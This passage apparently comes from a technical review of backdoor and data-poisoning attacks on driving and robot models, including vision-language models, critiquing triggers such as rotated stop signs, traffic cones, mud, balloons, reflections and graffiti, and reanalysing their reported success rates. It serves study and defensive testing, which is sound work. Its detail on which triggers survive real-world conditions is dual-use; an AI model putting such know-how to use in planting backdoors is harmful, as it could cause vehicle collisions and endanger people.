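Except for the 15-degree trigger, which was already weak in the digital images, the backdoor worked about as well in photographs of the real sign as in the digital images. The percentages for photographs are multiples of 1/90, so they are probably averages over three trained models tested on the same 30 pictures. With 30 pictures, a rate of 94.4% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99%. The example pictures show one sign against one background, and there are no separate results for different distances.

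A sign can activate the backdoor without being at the exact trigger angle. In digital tests, a model trained with a 90-degree trigger gave the attacker's label at least half the time between 75 and 110 degrees, so a slight tilt of the camera should not matter. Rotating the training images can shift this range. When Wu and colleagues randomly rotated all of them by up to 45 degrees, a 30-degree trigger almost stopped working at 30 degrees but worked at 65 to 80 degrees, so a test at only the original angle would miss the backdoor.

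The rotated sign also worked as a trigger in degraded images. Strong JPEG compression and noise reduced success on the photographs by at most about 10%, while blur reduced it by about 30%. A stop sign is a regular octagon, so its outline looks the same after a turn of 45 or 90 degrees, and the model must have relied on the lettering. The letters form a pale band across the sign, and its direction is visible even in a blurred picture, which may be why blur did not disable the trigger.

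### Two cones beside the lane

A lane detector outputs a series of points that trace each lane boundary. It has no label for the attacker to change, so the tester has to decide how far the points must move before the attack counts as a success.

In *Clean-Annotation Backdoor Attack against Lane Detection Systems in the Wild*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger. The cones stood close together in the next lane, near the boundary, with one upright and the other on its side. The trigger required both this arrangement and this position, and Han and colleagues found no such pair in TuSimple, a public set of motorway images. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of its 3,626 training images and redrew the lane boundary in the wrong direction.

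The introduction gives a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned. This figure needs caution, because the final version of the paper abandons success rates for its main results. An appendix there describes the conventional success rates as very low. Han and colleagues argue that those rates are misleading because they count every lane boundary, whereas the attack affects only the lane the car is in. They measure an angle instead:

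$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

*P_s* is the car's position, *P_g* is the end of the true lane and *P_t* is the end of the lane the model detects. Each lane's end is the midpoint between the far ends of its two boundaries. The table gives the average angle for four kinds of detector, each tested on 50 images with the cones and the same 50 without them.

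| Detector | Clean model, cones | Backdoored model, no cones | Backdoored model, cones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

The controls in the first two columns rule out the possibility that cones confuse any lane detector. In a second version of the attack, which used image scaling to make the annotations look correct, the average angles ranged from 21 to 35 degrees.

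The number of pixels in the trigger doesn't explain the differences between detectors. The cones had more effect on PolyLaneNet, which shrinks a picture from 1,280 pixels wide to 320, than on UltraFast, which shrinks it only to 800.

An average angle doesn't show how often the attack failed. A mean of 23 degrees could come from 50 images at 23 degrees, or from 33 at 35 degrees and 17 with no effect. Han and colleagues say the second version worked on "most samples" but don't give a count.

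The angle also appears to be measured in the picture, where perspective exaggerates it. If the nuScenes camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the horizon is halfway up the picture, a point 30 metres ahead and 5 degrees to one side appears about 16 degrees off when measured from the bottom centre. A 25-degree error in the table therefore doesn't mean the car would turn by 25 degrees.

For the physical tests, Han and colleagues put real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road. They used a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, each with a different camera. In one run, the ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, drove left and hit roadside trees. Han and colleagues also show the clean model at both sites on their project page, which makes it less likely that the site caused the errors.

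The collision is important evidence because the error must have lasted long enough to steer the vehicle off the road, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. The physical results are pictures and videos, without a success rate or a stated number of runs. They cover several distances between the cones and the camera, but the text doesn't give these distances in metres.

### Mud without a fixed shape

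A trigger with a fixed arrangement can be unreliable on the road because perspective changes its proportions with distance. With the same camera, a square metre of road is 64 pixels wide and less than 5 pixels high from 20 metres away, but 127 pixels wide and 17 pixels high from 10 metres away. A model that has learned the trigger's exact layout may recognise it at only some distances.

BadLANE, a 2024 attack on lane detectors, avoids this problem by using scattered, mud-like pixels with no fixed shape. If the arrangement differs in every poisoned image, the model can't reduce its training error by memorising an outline and has to rely on shared features such as colour and texture, which change less with viewpoint. To prepare for changes in weather and light, the designers also used meta-learning, which is meant to help a model adapt to new conditions.

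*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared BadLANE with other attacks on digital images. On CULane, a large set of mostly urban road images, BadLANE's averages on four detectors ranged from 55% to 69%. The paper's version of Han and colleagues' attack, with its trigger in a fixed position, had averages from 63% to 69% and was better on every detector, though sometimes only slightly. On TuSimple, the two attacks were within four percentage points of each other on every detector, and each was ahead on two.

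This is not a fair test of shapelessness, because a fixed trigger has an advantage when it appears in the test just as it did in training. A better test would show both triggers to the same models from several distances and angles. BadLANE's physical tests don't settle the question either. Liao and colleagues describe them as controlled "sandbox" tests, so they are weaker evidence about real roads than Han and colleagues' drives.

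Like the bandana in the face tests, a shapeless trigger is likely to have harmless lookalikes, such as mud at a farm exit. Liao and colleagues found no mud-like textures in their clean data, so testing on ordinary images would not reveal accidental activations.

### Generated objects in sensitive places

Liao and colleagues' own attack, DBALD, finds the part of the road where small changes would most affect the detector's output, then uses an image generator to paint the trigger there, either a cone or a patch of mud. The attacker needs the training data and knowledge of the detector's design. In the main tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned.

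One attack goal was to shift all lanes sideways by 60 pixels. For LaneATT on CULane, the success rate was 74.2% with generated mud and 68.5% when the mud was placed at random in the poisoned images, so the choice of position helped but was not essential. This matters because a real object's position in the image changes as the car moves.

Trigger size had a larger effect, with a success rate of 74% for an area of 40 by 40 pixels and 32% for one of 10 by 10. With the nuScenes camera, an object 40 centimetres wide covers 40 pixels at about 13 metres and 10 pixels at about 51 metres. It isn't clear whether Liao and colleagues retrained the model for each size. If they didn't, these figures suggest how the effect fades with distance.

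The physical test used 100 photographs of real cones, of two types with different shapes and colours, taken on four closed roads by day and by night. The attack success rate on LaneATT was 57%. Adding effects to the photographs with software lowered it to 45% for rain, 48% for blur and 49% for partial covering. On a separate set of 50 photographs with real mud, the rate was 62%.

Rain cut the attack's original success by about a fifth, though Liao and colleagues call the losses from rain, blur and covering slight. Rain added to the pictures may also disrupt the attack less than real rain, which wets the lens and makes the road reflect light. Without the detector's accuracy on altered pictures that lack the trigger, we can't tell whether the rain weakened the trigger or made all lanes harder to find.

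On CULane's night images, Liao and colleagues' generated cones succeeded 70% of the time on LaneATT, compared with 74% in normal conditions, and the success rate of generated mud fell from 75% to 67%. They suggest that cones are easier to see in poor light. But another detector's ordinary accuracy fell from 85% to 77% at night, so part of the loss may again have nothing to do with the trigger.

The reported false-positive rate of 8.2% is not a false activation rate, because it is based on how similar harmless patterns look to the trigger and not on the detector's output. The physical test still needs a count of how often the detected lanes shifted on the same roads without cones or mud.

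### Digital and physical results side by side

| Study | Trigger and model | Digital result | Physical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BadNets* | Yellow square, sign detector | 90.3% | One photograph, successful |
| Wu and colleagues | Sign turned 45°, 0.05% poisoned | 90.0% | 94.4%, 30 photographs |
| Han and colleagues | Two cones, LaneATT | 25.7° average error | Pictures and videos, no rate |
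| Liao and colleagues | Cone, LaneATT | 70% to 74%, depending on light | 57%, 100 photographs |
| Liao and colleagues | Mud, LaneATT | 67% to 75%, depending on light | 62%, 50 photographs |

The rotated sign remained just as effective on the real road, while the cone's effectiveness fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' poisoned examples were photographs of real signs, so rotating them in software gave nearly the same picture as rotating the sign itself. DBALD's model was trained on cones and mud drawn by a generator. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to not having retrained the model on real scenes.

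The inputs also differed, because a sign classifier usually receives a picture cropped to the sign and resized, which removes much of the effect of distance. A lane detector receives a picture of the whole road, so a distant cone stays small. The closed roads may also have looked unlike CULane's streets, and a change of scene can weaken a trigger even when the camera records it perfectly.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. For shifted lanes, Liao and colleagues define success as the share of lane points that land where the attacker wanted them, apparently to within 20 pixels. They don't say whether the 57% is also a share of points or a share of the 100 photographs. If it is a share of photographs, its 95% interval is 47% to 66%, and the interval for the mud is 48% to 74%.

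The digital 74% is also a stronger result for the attacker than it looks, because the backdoored detector placed only 74% of points correctly on clean images by the same 20-pixel rule. The trigger therefore shifted the lanes about as reliably as the detector could find them. To interpret the physical 57%, we would need the detector's accuracy on those closed roads without the trigger.

The lane-detection studies' success rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies define success differently. Suppose a road has four lane boundaries and the trigger moves only the one to the car's left. An early version of Han and colleagues' paper counts the whole image as a success if one boundary is badly wrong. If the attacker wanted all four to move, a rule based on the share of boundary points moved would give about 25%, even though that one error could send the car into oncoming traffic.

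The choice of dataset also makes a large difference. Liao and colleagues' version of Han and colleagues' attack, tested on LaneATT with shifted lanes, scored 90% on TuSimple but 64% on CULane. The difference between Han and colleagues' 96% and DBALD's 74% is therefore not evidence that cones in a fixed arrangement work better than generated objects.

### From single photographs to a whole approach

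A success rate for separate photographs doesn't show how long an error would last. If the trigger works in 57% of photographs, it might work in just over half the frames of every approach, or in every frame of 57% of approaches and none of the rest. Software that averages its output over many frames would reduce the error in the first case, but in the second it would follow the wrong lane in more than half of the approaches.

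A rough calculation shows how quickly a false lane could cause harm. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, leaving 0.95 metres on each side. If a false lane leads it 5 degrees off course at 54 km/h, it drifts sideways at 1.3 metres a second and reaches the line after about 0.7 seconds, or 22 frames. A real car would take longer because it can't change direction instantly.

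The tester should drive past the trigger repeatedly and treat each approach as one test. Useful measurements for each approach are the distances at which the error starts and stops, its longest unbroken duration, and how far the planned path moves in metres. With the nuScenes camera, a shift of 60 pixels is about half a metre at a distance of 10 metres but 1.4 metres at 30 metres. The usual controls are the same drives without the trigger and the same drives with a clean model.

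## Testing driving assistants built on vision-language models

A lane detector locates lane lines, so a tester can measure its error in metres. A VLM used as a driving assistant outputs text, such as advice to slow down for a cyclist, which other software must convert into speed and steering. Researchers who have planted backdoors in driving VLMs seem so far to have scored only the text.

### How advice becomes movement

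Ni and colleagues describe the usual design as a hybrid of a VLM and a conventional planner. The car sends its camera images to the VLM and prompts it for a general decision, for example about merging into heavy traffic. The planner then converts the decision into control signals at a high rate.

Some newer designs predict the car's path from the VLM's internal features instead of its text. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes one, nuVLA, in which the VLM learns to write out its reasoning about the scene and a separate module predicts the path. A backdoor in such a model might change the path without changing the text, or the reverse, so a tester would have to score both.

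Other parts of the driving system may also block a model's bad outputs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests of adversarial examples on complete driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One example caused a model to predict a left turn, but the agent's GPS-based rules cancelled the effect. A rule against accelerating towards a pedestrian could block a backdoor's effect in the same way.

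The harm from wrong answers also depends on how many come in a row. In the simulated drives of *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving VLMs, the model's decisions take effect four times a second. If the planner responds to advice to accelerate suddenly by gaining 3 metres per second every second, one wrong answer adds less than 3 km/h before the next can correct it. Eight in a row, over two seconds, add about 22 km/h.

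### Objects edited into street scenes

For their BadVLMDriver attack, Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add the trigger object to 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes. A language model then rewrote the VLM's normal answer so that it recommended the attacker's action. They paired each edited image with the original image and the untampered VLM's answer to it.

Each pair contains two nearly identical street scenes that differ mainly in the object, and the two scenes come with different advice. Training minimises a blended loss, the general training formula given earlier with weight α on the poisoned part and 1 − α on the clean part, so λ = α/(1 − α). Values of α between 1/6 and 2/3, or λ between 0.2 and 2, gave the best balance of attack success and false activations. False activations were relatively common when α was 5/6 or higher.

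The main test used another 1,000 nuScenes images, with and without an object edited in. Ni and colleagues tried five objects and two behaviours on two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the false activation rate.

| Trigger | Brake suddenly, LLaVA-1.5 | Brake suddenly, MiniGPT-4 | Accelerate suddenly, LLaVA-1.5 | Accelerate suddenly, MiniGPT-4 |
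| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic cone | 89.3% / 3.7% | 74.2% / 2.4% | 87.6% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 0.0% |
| Balloon | 80.4% / 0.3% | 71.0% / 2.9% | 89.5% / 1.1% | 78.7% / 0.0% |
| Football | 70.5% / 1.1% | 67.4% / 3.5% | 65.2% / 0.5% | 66.4% / 0.2% |
| Rose | 67.6% / 1.9% | 57.1% / 2.6% | 70.1% / 1.8% | 60.7% / 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% / 0.9% | 65.2% / 2.3% | 57.8% / 2.1% | 64.7% / 0.0% |

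LLaVA-1.5 averages 74% and MiniGPT-4 67%. Ni and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learned the link better because the attack also trained its language model, whereas MiniGPT-4's stayed fixed. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

The false activation rates are low, but the backdoors do not cause all of the false activations. On MiniGPT-4, every braking backdoor has a rate between 2.3% and 3.5%, while no acceleration backdoor exceeds 0.3%. Some street scenes probably lead even a clean model to recommend hard braking. A football in the road is also a reason to brake, with or without a backdoor. Ni and colleagues report no clean-model results on the triggered images, so the acceleration results are better evidence of a backdoor. The cone trigger's 3.7% false activation rate may have another cause, since nuScenes contains real traffic cones and some of the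 supposedly trigger-free images may have shown one.

LLaVA-1.5's lowest score with any of the backdoors was 79.5 on VQAv2, down from 79.8 without one, and 62.9 on GQA, down from 63.3. Both benchmarks ask questions about images, but neither tests driving, so the scores don't show whether the model's ordinary driving advice got worse.

### When a higher success rate means a worse backdoor

Ni and colleagues removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. In one version, they used a fixed sentence for the attacker's advice instead of rewriting each answer. In another, they left out the clean copies. Leaving these out had earlier made the football model give the attacker's answer on every image. The table again lists success, then false activation, for LLaVA-1.5.

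| Training | Brake, football | Brake, balloon | Accelerate, football | Accelerate, balloon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 70.5% / 1.1% | 80.4% / 0.3% | 65.2% / 0.5% | 83.3% / 0.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 95.0% / 64.7% | 96.2% / 34.9% | 97.3% / 82.7% | 96.1% / 37.6% |
| No clean copies | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 96.3% | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 99.9% |

Both changes raised the success rate but made the backdoor less dependent on the trigger. With the full method, adding a football to the image raised the rate of advice to accelerate by about 65 percentage points. With the fixed sentence, the increase was only 15 points, because the model already gave that advice on most trigger-free images. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the repeated sentence and produced it regardless of the image.

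One entry in this table doesn't match the main results. For the balloon and acceleration, the main table has 89.5% success and 1.1% false activation, while this table has 83.3% and 0.3% for what should be the same model. The paper's introduction pairs the 0.3% with a 92% success rate, which comes from photographs. But Ni and colleagues report no test on photographs without the trigger, so the 0.3% seems to come from the nuScenes images.

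### Whether the model learned the object or the editing

The same editor made the training images and the triggered test images, so a model that had learned to detect only traces of the editing would do well on the 1,000 synthetic trigger images but fail to respond to a real balloon.

Real photographs don't have these traces. Ni and colleagues tested the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 on photographs taken at various distances and in various settings. They took some themselves and collected the others online. The table compares the success rates.

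| Trigger | Photographs, as stated | Brake, synthetic → photographs | Accelerate, synthetic → photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic cone | 25 | 89.3% → 70% | 87.6% → 65% |
| Balloon | 100 | 80.4% → 70% | 89.5% → 92% |
| Football | 25 | 70.5% → 92% | 65.2% → 92% |

The photographs make it unlikely that the model had learned only editing traces. They are less useful for estimating how often each object works, partly because some success rates don't match the number of photographs. With 25 photographs, every rate must be a multiple of 4%, but the cone's 70% would mean 17.5 successes. Reordering the rows doesn't fix the mismatch, because two of them must come from 25 photographs and only the football's figures are both multiples of 4%. The cone's figures would fit 20 photographs, with 14 and 13 successes, or an average over repeated runs. If there were 20, the 95% intervals would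 be 48% to 85% for braking and 43% to 82% for acceleration. The 92% for the balloon and acceleration, on which the headline claim is based, does fit 100 photographs.

With photographs of the real objects instead of synthetic images, attack success fell by about 20 percentage points for the cone and rose by more than 20 for the football. The rise would make sense if the image editor sometimes failed to draw a recognisable football, because some "triggered" test images would then contain no trigger. Ni and colleagues list the quality of the editing model as a limitation. The photographs may also show the football at a more favourable size. Either way, success on synthetic trigger images isn't an upper limit on success with the real object, even though generated cones did better than real ones in the lane-detection tests.

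The balloon's apparent size could matter a great deal. A balloon that takes up a tenth of a photograph's width is about 34 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5's padded input. A 30-centimetre balloon would have to be about 2.4 metres from the nuScenes camera to look that large, and at 10 metres it would be only 8 pixels wide. Ni and colleagues don't give the trigger's size or break the results down by distance, so the 92% may mostly describe balloons closer than a moving car could safely react to. They show some failures, which they say tended to occur in complicated scenes, such as one with many parked bicycles.

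A better test would use two photographs of each scene, one with the object and one without. The model learned its normal behaviour from nuScenes images, so photographs from other cameras might produce the attacker's advice even without the object. Every balloon photograph also shows a person holding the balloon, so the matching photograph should show the same person without it.

On their project page, Ni and colleagues show three example answers from the model and describe the accidents that could follow, such as a collision with people on motorcycles. All three answers are written suggestions that were not sent to a planner or used to control a car.

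### Further training on clean images

Ni and colleagues nearly removed the football backdoor from LLaVA-1.5, for both behaviours, using 3,000 clean images from nuScenes's rear camera. They also tried 600, 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400 images, and the attack success rate generally fell as the number of images rose.

Their objection to the cost is fair for a company that would otherwise install another firm's model unchanged. But a company that already adapts its VLM to its own cameras might remove the backdoor at little extra cost, without knowing it was there. Three thousand images is also not many for a carmaker with a test fleet, and is half the number of examples the attacker used.

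The test covers one model and one trigger. The football was among the weaker triggers on synthetic images, and a stronger one might take longer to remove. Ni and colleagues also don't report testing photographs after the extra training. Real footballs had worked better than edited ones, so a rate near zero on edited images would not guarantee the same for real footballs. An attacker who expected the extra training might also prepare for it.

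Little other evidence exists. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of driving models that turn images and instructions into actions, found only one framework for attacking and defending such models, and it covers robots that handle objects. According to the review, nobody has evaluated the broader defences for driving.

### Reflections that delay the answer

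Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, trained VLMs to begin with a long, irrelevant passage whenever the image contained a faint reflection. The passage was either a funny story or a false notice about a model update. The normal answer came only after it, so correct advice could arrive too late.

They made the reflections by adding a blurred picture of an object to the street image:

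$$x'=x+\alpha\,(x_R\otimes k)$$

Here *x* is the street image, *x_R* is the picture of the object, *k* is the filter that makes it look like a reflection, and α is a random strength between 0.1 and 0.3. A white area of the object therefore adds roughly 25 to 75 brightness levels. This trigger should survive moderate compression and shrinking because it is far stronger than the 4-level triggers in the JPEG example and its shapes are coarse, but Liu and colleagues didn't test compression or shrinking.

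The experiments used DriveLM, a set of questions about nuScenes scenes. Each question comes with pictures from six cameras. In the main test, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the reflection appeared only in the front camera's picture. The models were Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters and LLaMA-Adapter with 7 billion. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the long passage.

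| Reflected object | Qwen2-VL, story | Qwen2-VL, update notice | LLaMA-Adapter, story | LLaMA-Adapter, update notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4.5% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 0.03% | 19.5% | 13.4% | 28.9% |
| Bicycle | 21.5% | 38.5% | 24.0% | 42.9% |
| Motorbike | 5.8% | 12.3% | 28.1% | 41.9% |
| Bird | 0.1% | 43.1% | 14.0% | 32.0% |
| Person | 0% | 35.7% | 22.6% | 35.8% |

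These are the figures in the paper's own table. Its prose assigns the 38.5% and 42.9% for the bicycle to the opposite models.

The low success rates probably have more to do with how well the model learned each passage than with how faint the reflections were. A reflected person never made Qwen2-VL tell the story but made it produce the update notice 36% of the time, so the encoder must have passed on some information about the reflection. The amount of poisoned data also mattered. On LLaMA-Adapter, the bicycle's success rate rose from 2.9% with 5% of the data poisoned to 70.9% with 20%. Liu and colleagues report identical results for the story and the notice at every poisoning rate except 10%, so one set of figures may have been entered twice.

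The harm is hard to judge because the delay was measured in words instead of seconds. With motorbike reflections and the story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 words to 229. Only 28% of those attacks succeeded, so if the other answers stayed the same length, each successful attack added about 186 words. At an assumed 50 words a second, that would take 3.7 seconds, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 56 metres.

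But the same arithmetic casts doubt on the scenario, because the normal answer of 177 words would already take 3.5 seconds, and no planner could wait that long in an emergency. A system built for quick decisions would probably require a short answer in a fixed format or stop the VLM after a time limit. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusually long answers.

Liu and colleagues also moved the reflection from one camera to another. When a model was trained with reflections in the front camera's picture, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with the test reflection in the same picture and 37.3% with it in the rear camera's. A model trained on rear reflections, however, rarely responded to front ones. The researchers think features learned from the front view are relevant to more of the model's other inputs.

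The backdoor also carried over between similar objects, such as bicycles and motorbikes, and to some extent between unrelated ones. This suggests the model had partly learned to respond to reflections in general. If so, ordinary reflections in glass or wet surfaces might activate it, but Liu and colleagues do not report a false activation rate.

Every reflection in these tests is a digital overlay. The formula adds reflected light to the light from the scene, as glass does. On a road, though, the strength of a reflection depends on the sun, the angle of the glass and the position of the camera, and the camera may adjust its exposure in response. The attacker would also have to place an object where its reflection reached the lens, which is much harder than tying a balloon to a post.

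### Graffiti and a change of language

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined graffiti on a wall with a change in the language of the question, for example from English to Chinese. They added all the graffiti to DriveLM images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and report no test with photographed graffiti, although they present graffiti as a trigger that blends into real streets.

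They attacked two versions, with 235 million and 769 million parameters, of a small question-answering model that they call DriveVLM. It combines a CLIP encoder with the T5 language model and is different from the driving system of the same name that Ni and colleagues cite. The table gives the attack success rates at poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, along with those of an ordinary BadNets patch.

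| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Language only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Graffiti and language | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| BadNets patch | 20%, 25%, 40% | 30%, 35%, 45% |

The language change accounts for most of the attack's success. On the larger model, the attack succeeded on average 12% of the time with graffiti alone, 95% with the language change alone, and 90% with both. At the lowest poisoning rate with graffiti alone, the larger model produced the attacker's output on 5% of triggered cases and 6.2% of trigger-free ones, so there is no sign that it had learned the trigger.

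Wang and colleagues attribute the patch's poor results to CLIP, which they say suppresses small patterns without meaning, whereas graffiti is meaningful. Their figures don't support this, because graffiti alone did about as well as the patch on the smaller model and much worse on the larger one. In the *BackdoorVLM* tests, a patch also reached 99% on LLaVA-1.5 with a fixed CLIP encoder.

All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases. If so, the 65% success rate for graffiti alone has a 95% interval of 43% to 82%, and the difference between 90% and 95% in a single test is one case. The false activation rates on the smaller model are consistent with 180 to 195 trigger-free cases. Even with no false activations in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 2%.

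Wang and colleagues say that the backdoor requires both triggers at once, but their comparison with single triggers doesn't establish this because it appears to use separate models, each trained on one kind of trigger. A direct test would be to give the model trained on both triggers a Chinese question about a street without graffiti. If that activated the backdoor, the graffiti would be unnecessary, and any Chinese-speaking passenger could set it off. The attacker would also need a way to influence the question, and in many cars the question would come from the software.

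### Tests that come closer to a moving car

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) measured the car's predicted path. They attacked a video world model, which takes four frames of a drive and predicts the next four. A second module uses the model's internal features to predict the path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. They edited the rider into the first four frames of nuScenes clips and left the later frames unchanged, so the model learned that the rider disappears.

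An attack succeeded only if the rider was missing from all four predicted frames and the path continued forward when the car should have slowed or stopped. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of triggered clips, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. When the test included clips with the rider in only some of the four frames, the rate fell to 64.8%. A parked van that briefly hides a real trigger might weaken its effect in the same way.

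Unlike Ni and colleagues, Shuai and colleagues included a control for editing traces. They made matching clips with lookalikes, and the success rate fell to 24.6% with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Editing alone therefore can't account for the 86.2% success rate, although both lookalikes activated the backdoor more often than a harmless object should. Shuai and colleagues don't clearly state how many clips they tested. Most of the main percentages fit 80 clips, which would give the 86.2% an interval of 77% to 92%, but an appendix lists only 28 triggered validation clips.

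These tests are open-loop, meaning that the model predicts a path from recorded video and its output cannot change the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's output and the camera records the scene from the new position, so errors can grow or correct themselves. Shuai and colleagues say they did not measure closed-loop collisions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a real vehicle in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, but their backdoor was in the vehicle's control program, not in a VLM. A language model wrote the program from a driver's instruction, and poisoned examples led the model to include a hidden defect. The defect took effect when the camera system recognised an A4-sized picture beside the road.

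The vehicle was supposed to stop behind some cardboard boxes on a closed road. It hit them in 8 of 10 runs with the picture and in none of 10 without it. The 95% confidence intervals for the collision rate are 49% to 94% with the picture and 0% to 28% without it, so even this small test shows a clear effect. In the two failed attacks, the camera system did not recognise the picture, which the researchers attribute to distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to brake in the last half second, too late to stop.

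They also ran a small robot car 20 times per task with the picture and 20 times without. The attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, but the robot also failed at its tasks in 20% to 25% of runs without the picture.

Closed-loop backdoor research also covers other kinds of driving model. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes simulated driving agents whose trigger is the movement of other vehicles. These agents use reinforcement learning and are not VLMs, and a movement pattern raises different robustness questions from a balloon that the camera may blur or shrink.

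Tools for closed-loop testing of a backdoored VLM are available. *DriveHierarchy* runs each VLM in CARLA together with SUMO, a traffic simulator, and restarts CARLA for every scenario so that one run can't affect the next. It also stops a batch if the car has moved without a valid answer from the VLM. In a backdoor test, that fault could easily be mistaken for a failed trigger.

The simulator draws the balloon as a computer graphic, and a model that learned its trigger from edited photographs might not respond to it. The tester should therefore first check that the trigger works in still frames from the simulator. The tester should also account for image size, because *DriveHierarchy* sends the model a front view 800 pixels wide. If its field of view matched the nuScenes camera's, the balloon at 10 metres would be 19 pixels wide, compared with 8 in LLaVA-1.5's input.

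That difference is one reason to repeat the tests on current models. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023 and Qwen2-VL from 2024, and the graffiti test used a model with fewer than a billion parameters. A newer VLM that accepts larger images may detect a balloon from much further away, which would give the backdoor more time to act. It may also be better at recognising that a child is holding the balloon. Nobody has tested whether that would make the attacker's advice harder to implant.

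## Testing physical triggers on robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot directly, without the planner that a driving assistant's advice must pass through before anything moves. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movement. *BadVLA* (2025), an early study of backdoors in these models, describes the output for a robot arm as seven numbers: three shift the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The model works in a closed loop, choosing each movement from an image taken after the previous one, and a task can take hundreds of steps.

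As with lane detectors, we can't infer much about a whole task from a trigger's success rate on single images. If a task takes 200 movements and a trigger works on 99% of images, independently each time, the robot would follow the attacker's plan at every step in only 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰). But one wrong movement at a bad moment may spoil the task, so a trigger that worked on far fewer images could still make most runs fail. Real errors aren't independent and robots recover from some of them, but it is clearly much easier to make a robot fail than to make it follow an attacker's plan.

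### Failed tasks and chosen movements

*TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, shows three attacks on a simulated task of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the robot arm moves away from the groceries. Under DropVLA, the arm approaches one of them, but its gripper opens. Under GoBA, whose trigger is a physical box, the arm picks up the box and carries it instead. A tester who recorded only whether the groceries reached the basket would record the same result for all three attacks.

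In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use separate attack success rates for robots that fail their task, robots that freeze or stop responding, and robots that carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. They warn that the first rate is hard to interpret because a robot may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Untampered VLAs often fail. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) searched for the most harmful spotlight settings and concluded that current models are vulnerable to ordinary physical variation, not just to sophisticated attacks. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which tests models on real robots, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Its lighting changed from day to day and its cameras drifted, but altered backgrounds and partly covered images made little difference to the models' outputs. The findings differ partly because the first study looked for the worst case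 and the second for typical ones. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found little sensitivity to backgrounds, but models without a camera on the robot's wrist coped much worse with changed lighting. A tester who moves a lamp to see whether a trigger still works therefore needs to repeat the usual controls in the new light.

*BadVLA* builds some of these controls into its score:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{B_{\text{trigger}}}{C_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{B_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{none}}}\right)$$

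*B* is the share of tasks that the backdoored model completes, and *C* is the share that a clean model completes, each measured with or without the trigger. The first factor measures how much of the clean model's success disappears when the trigger is present. The second lowers the score if the backdoored model has become worse at ordinary tasks. The paper calls the result an attack success rate, but it isn't a share of runs, and any failure counts as a success for the attacker.

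### Compression and noise in simulation

*BadVLA* trained the model's image-processing part to produce very different features when the trigger was present, then froze that part and trained the rest on clean data. The resulting robot starts normally and gradually drifts off course. The tests used OpenVLA, an openly available model, on four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested an attack called INFUSE on the same benchmark, with objects such as a blue mug as triggers. They used the same score. Both studies compressed the images or added random noise:

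| Attack | Processing | Ordinary tasks completed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadVLA | None | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| BadVLA | JPEG, quality 20 | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| BadVLA | Noise, 0.08 | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| INFUSE | None | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| INFUSE | JPEG, quality 20 | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| INFUSE | Noise, 0.08 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The figures are averages over the four groups of tasks. At these settings, the lowest BadVLA score for a single group was 88.2%, which occurred with noise.

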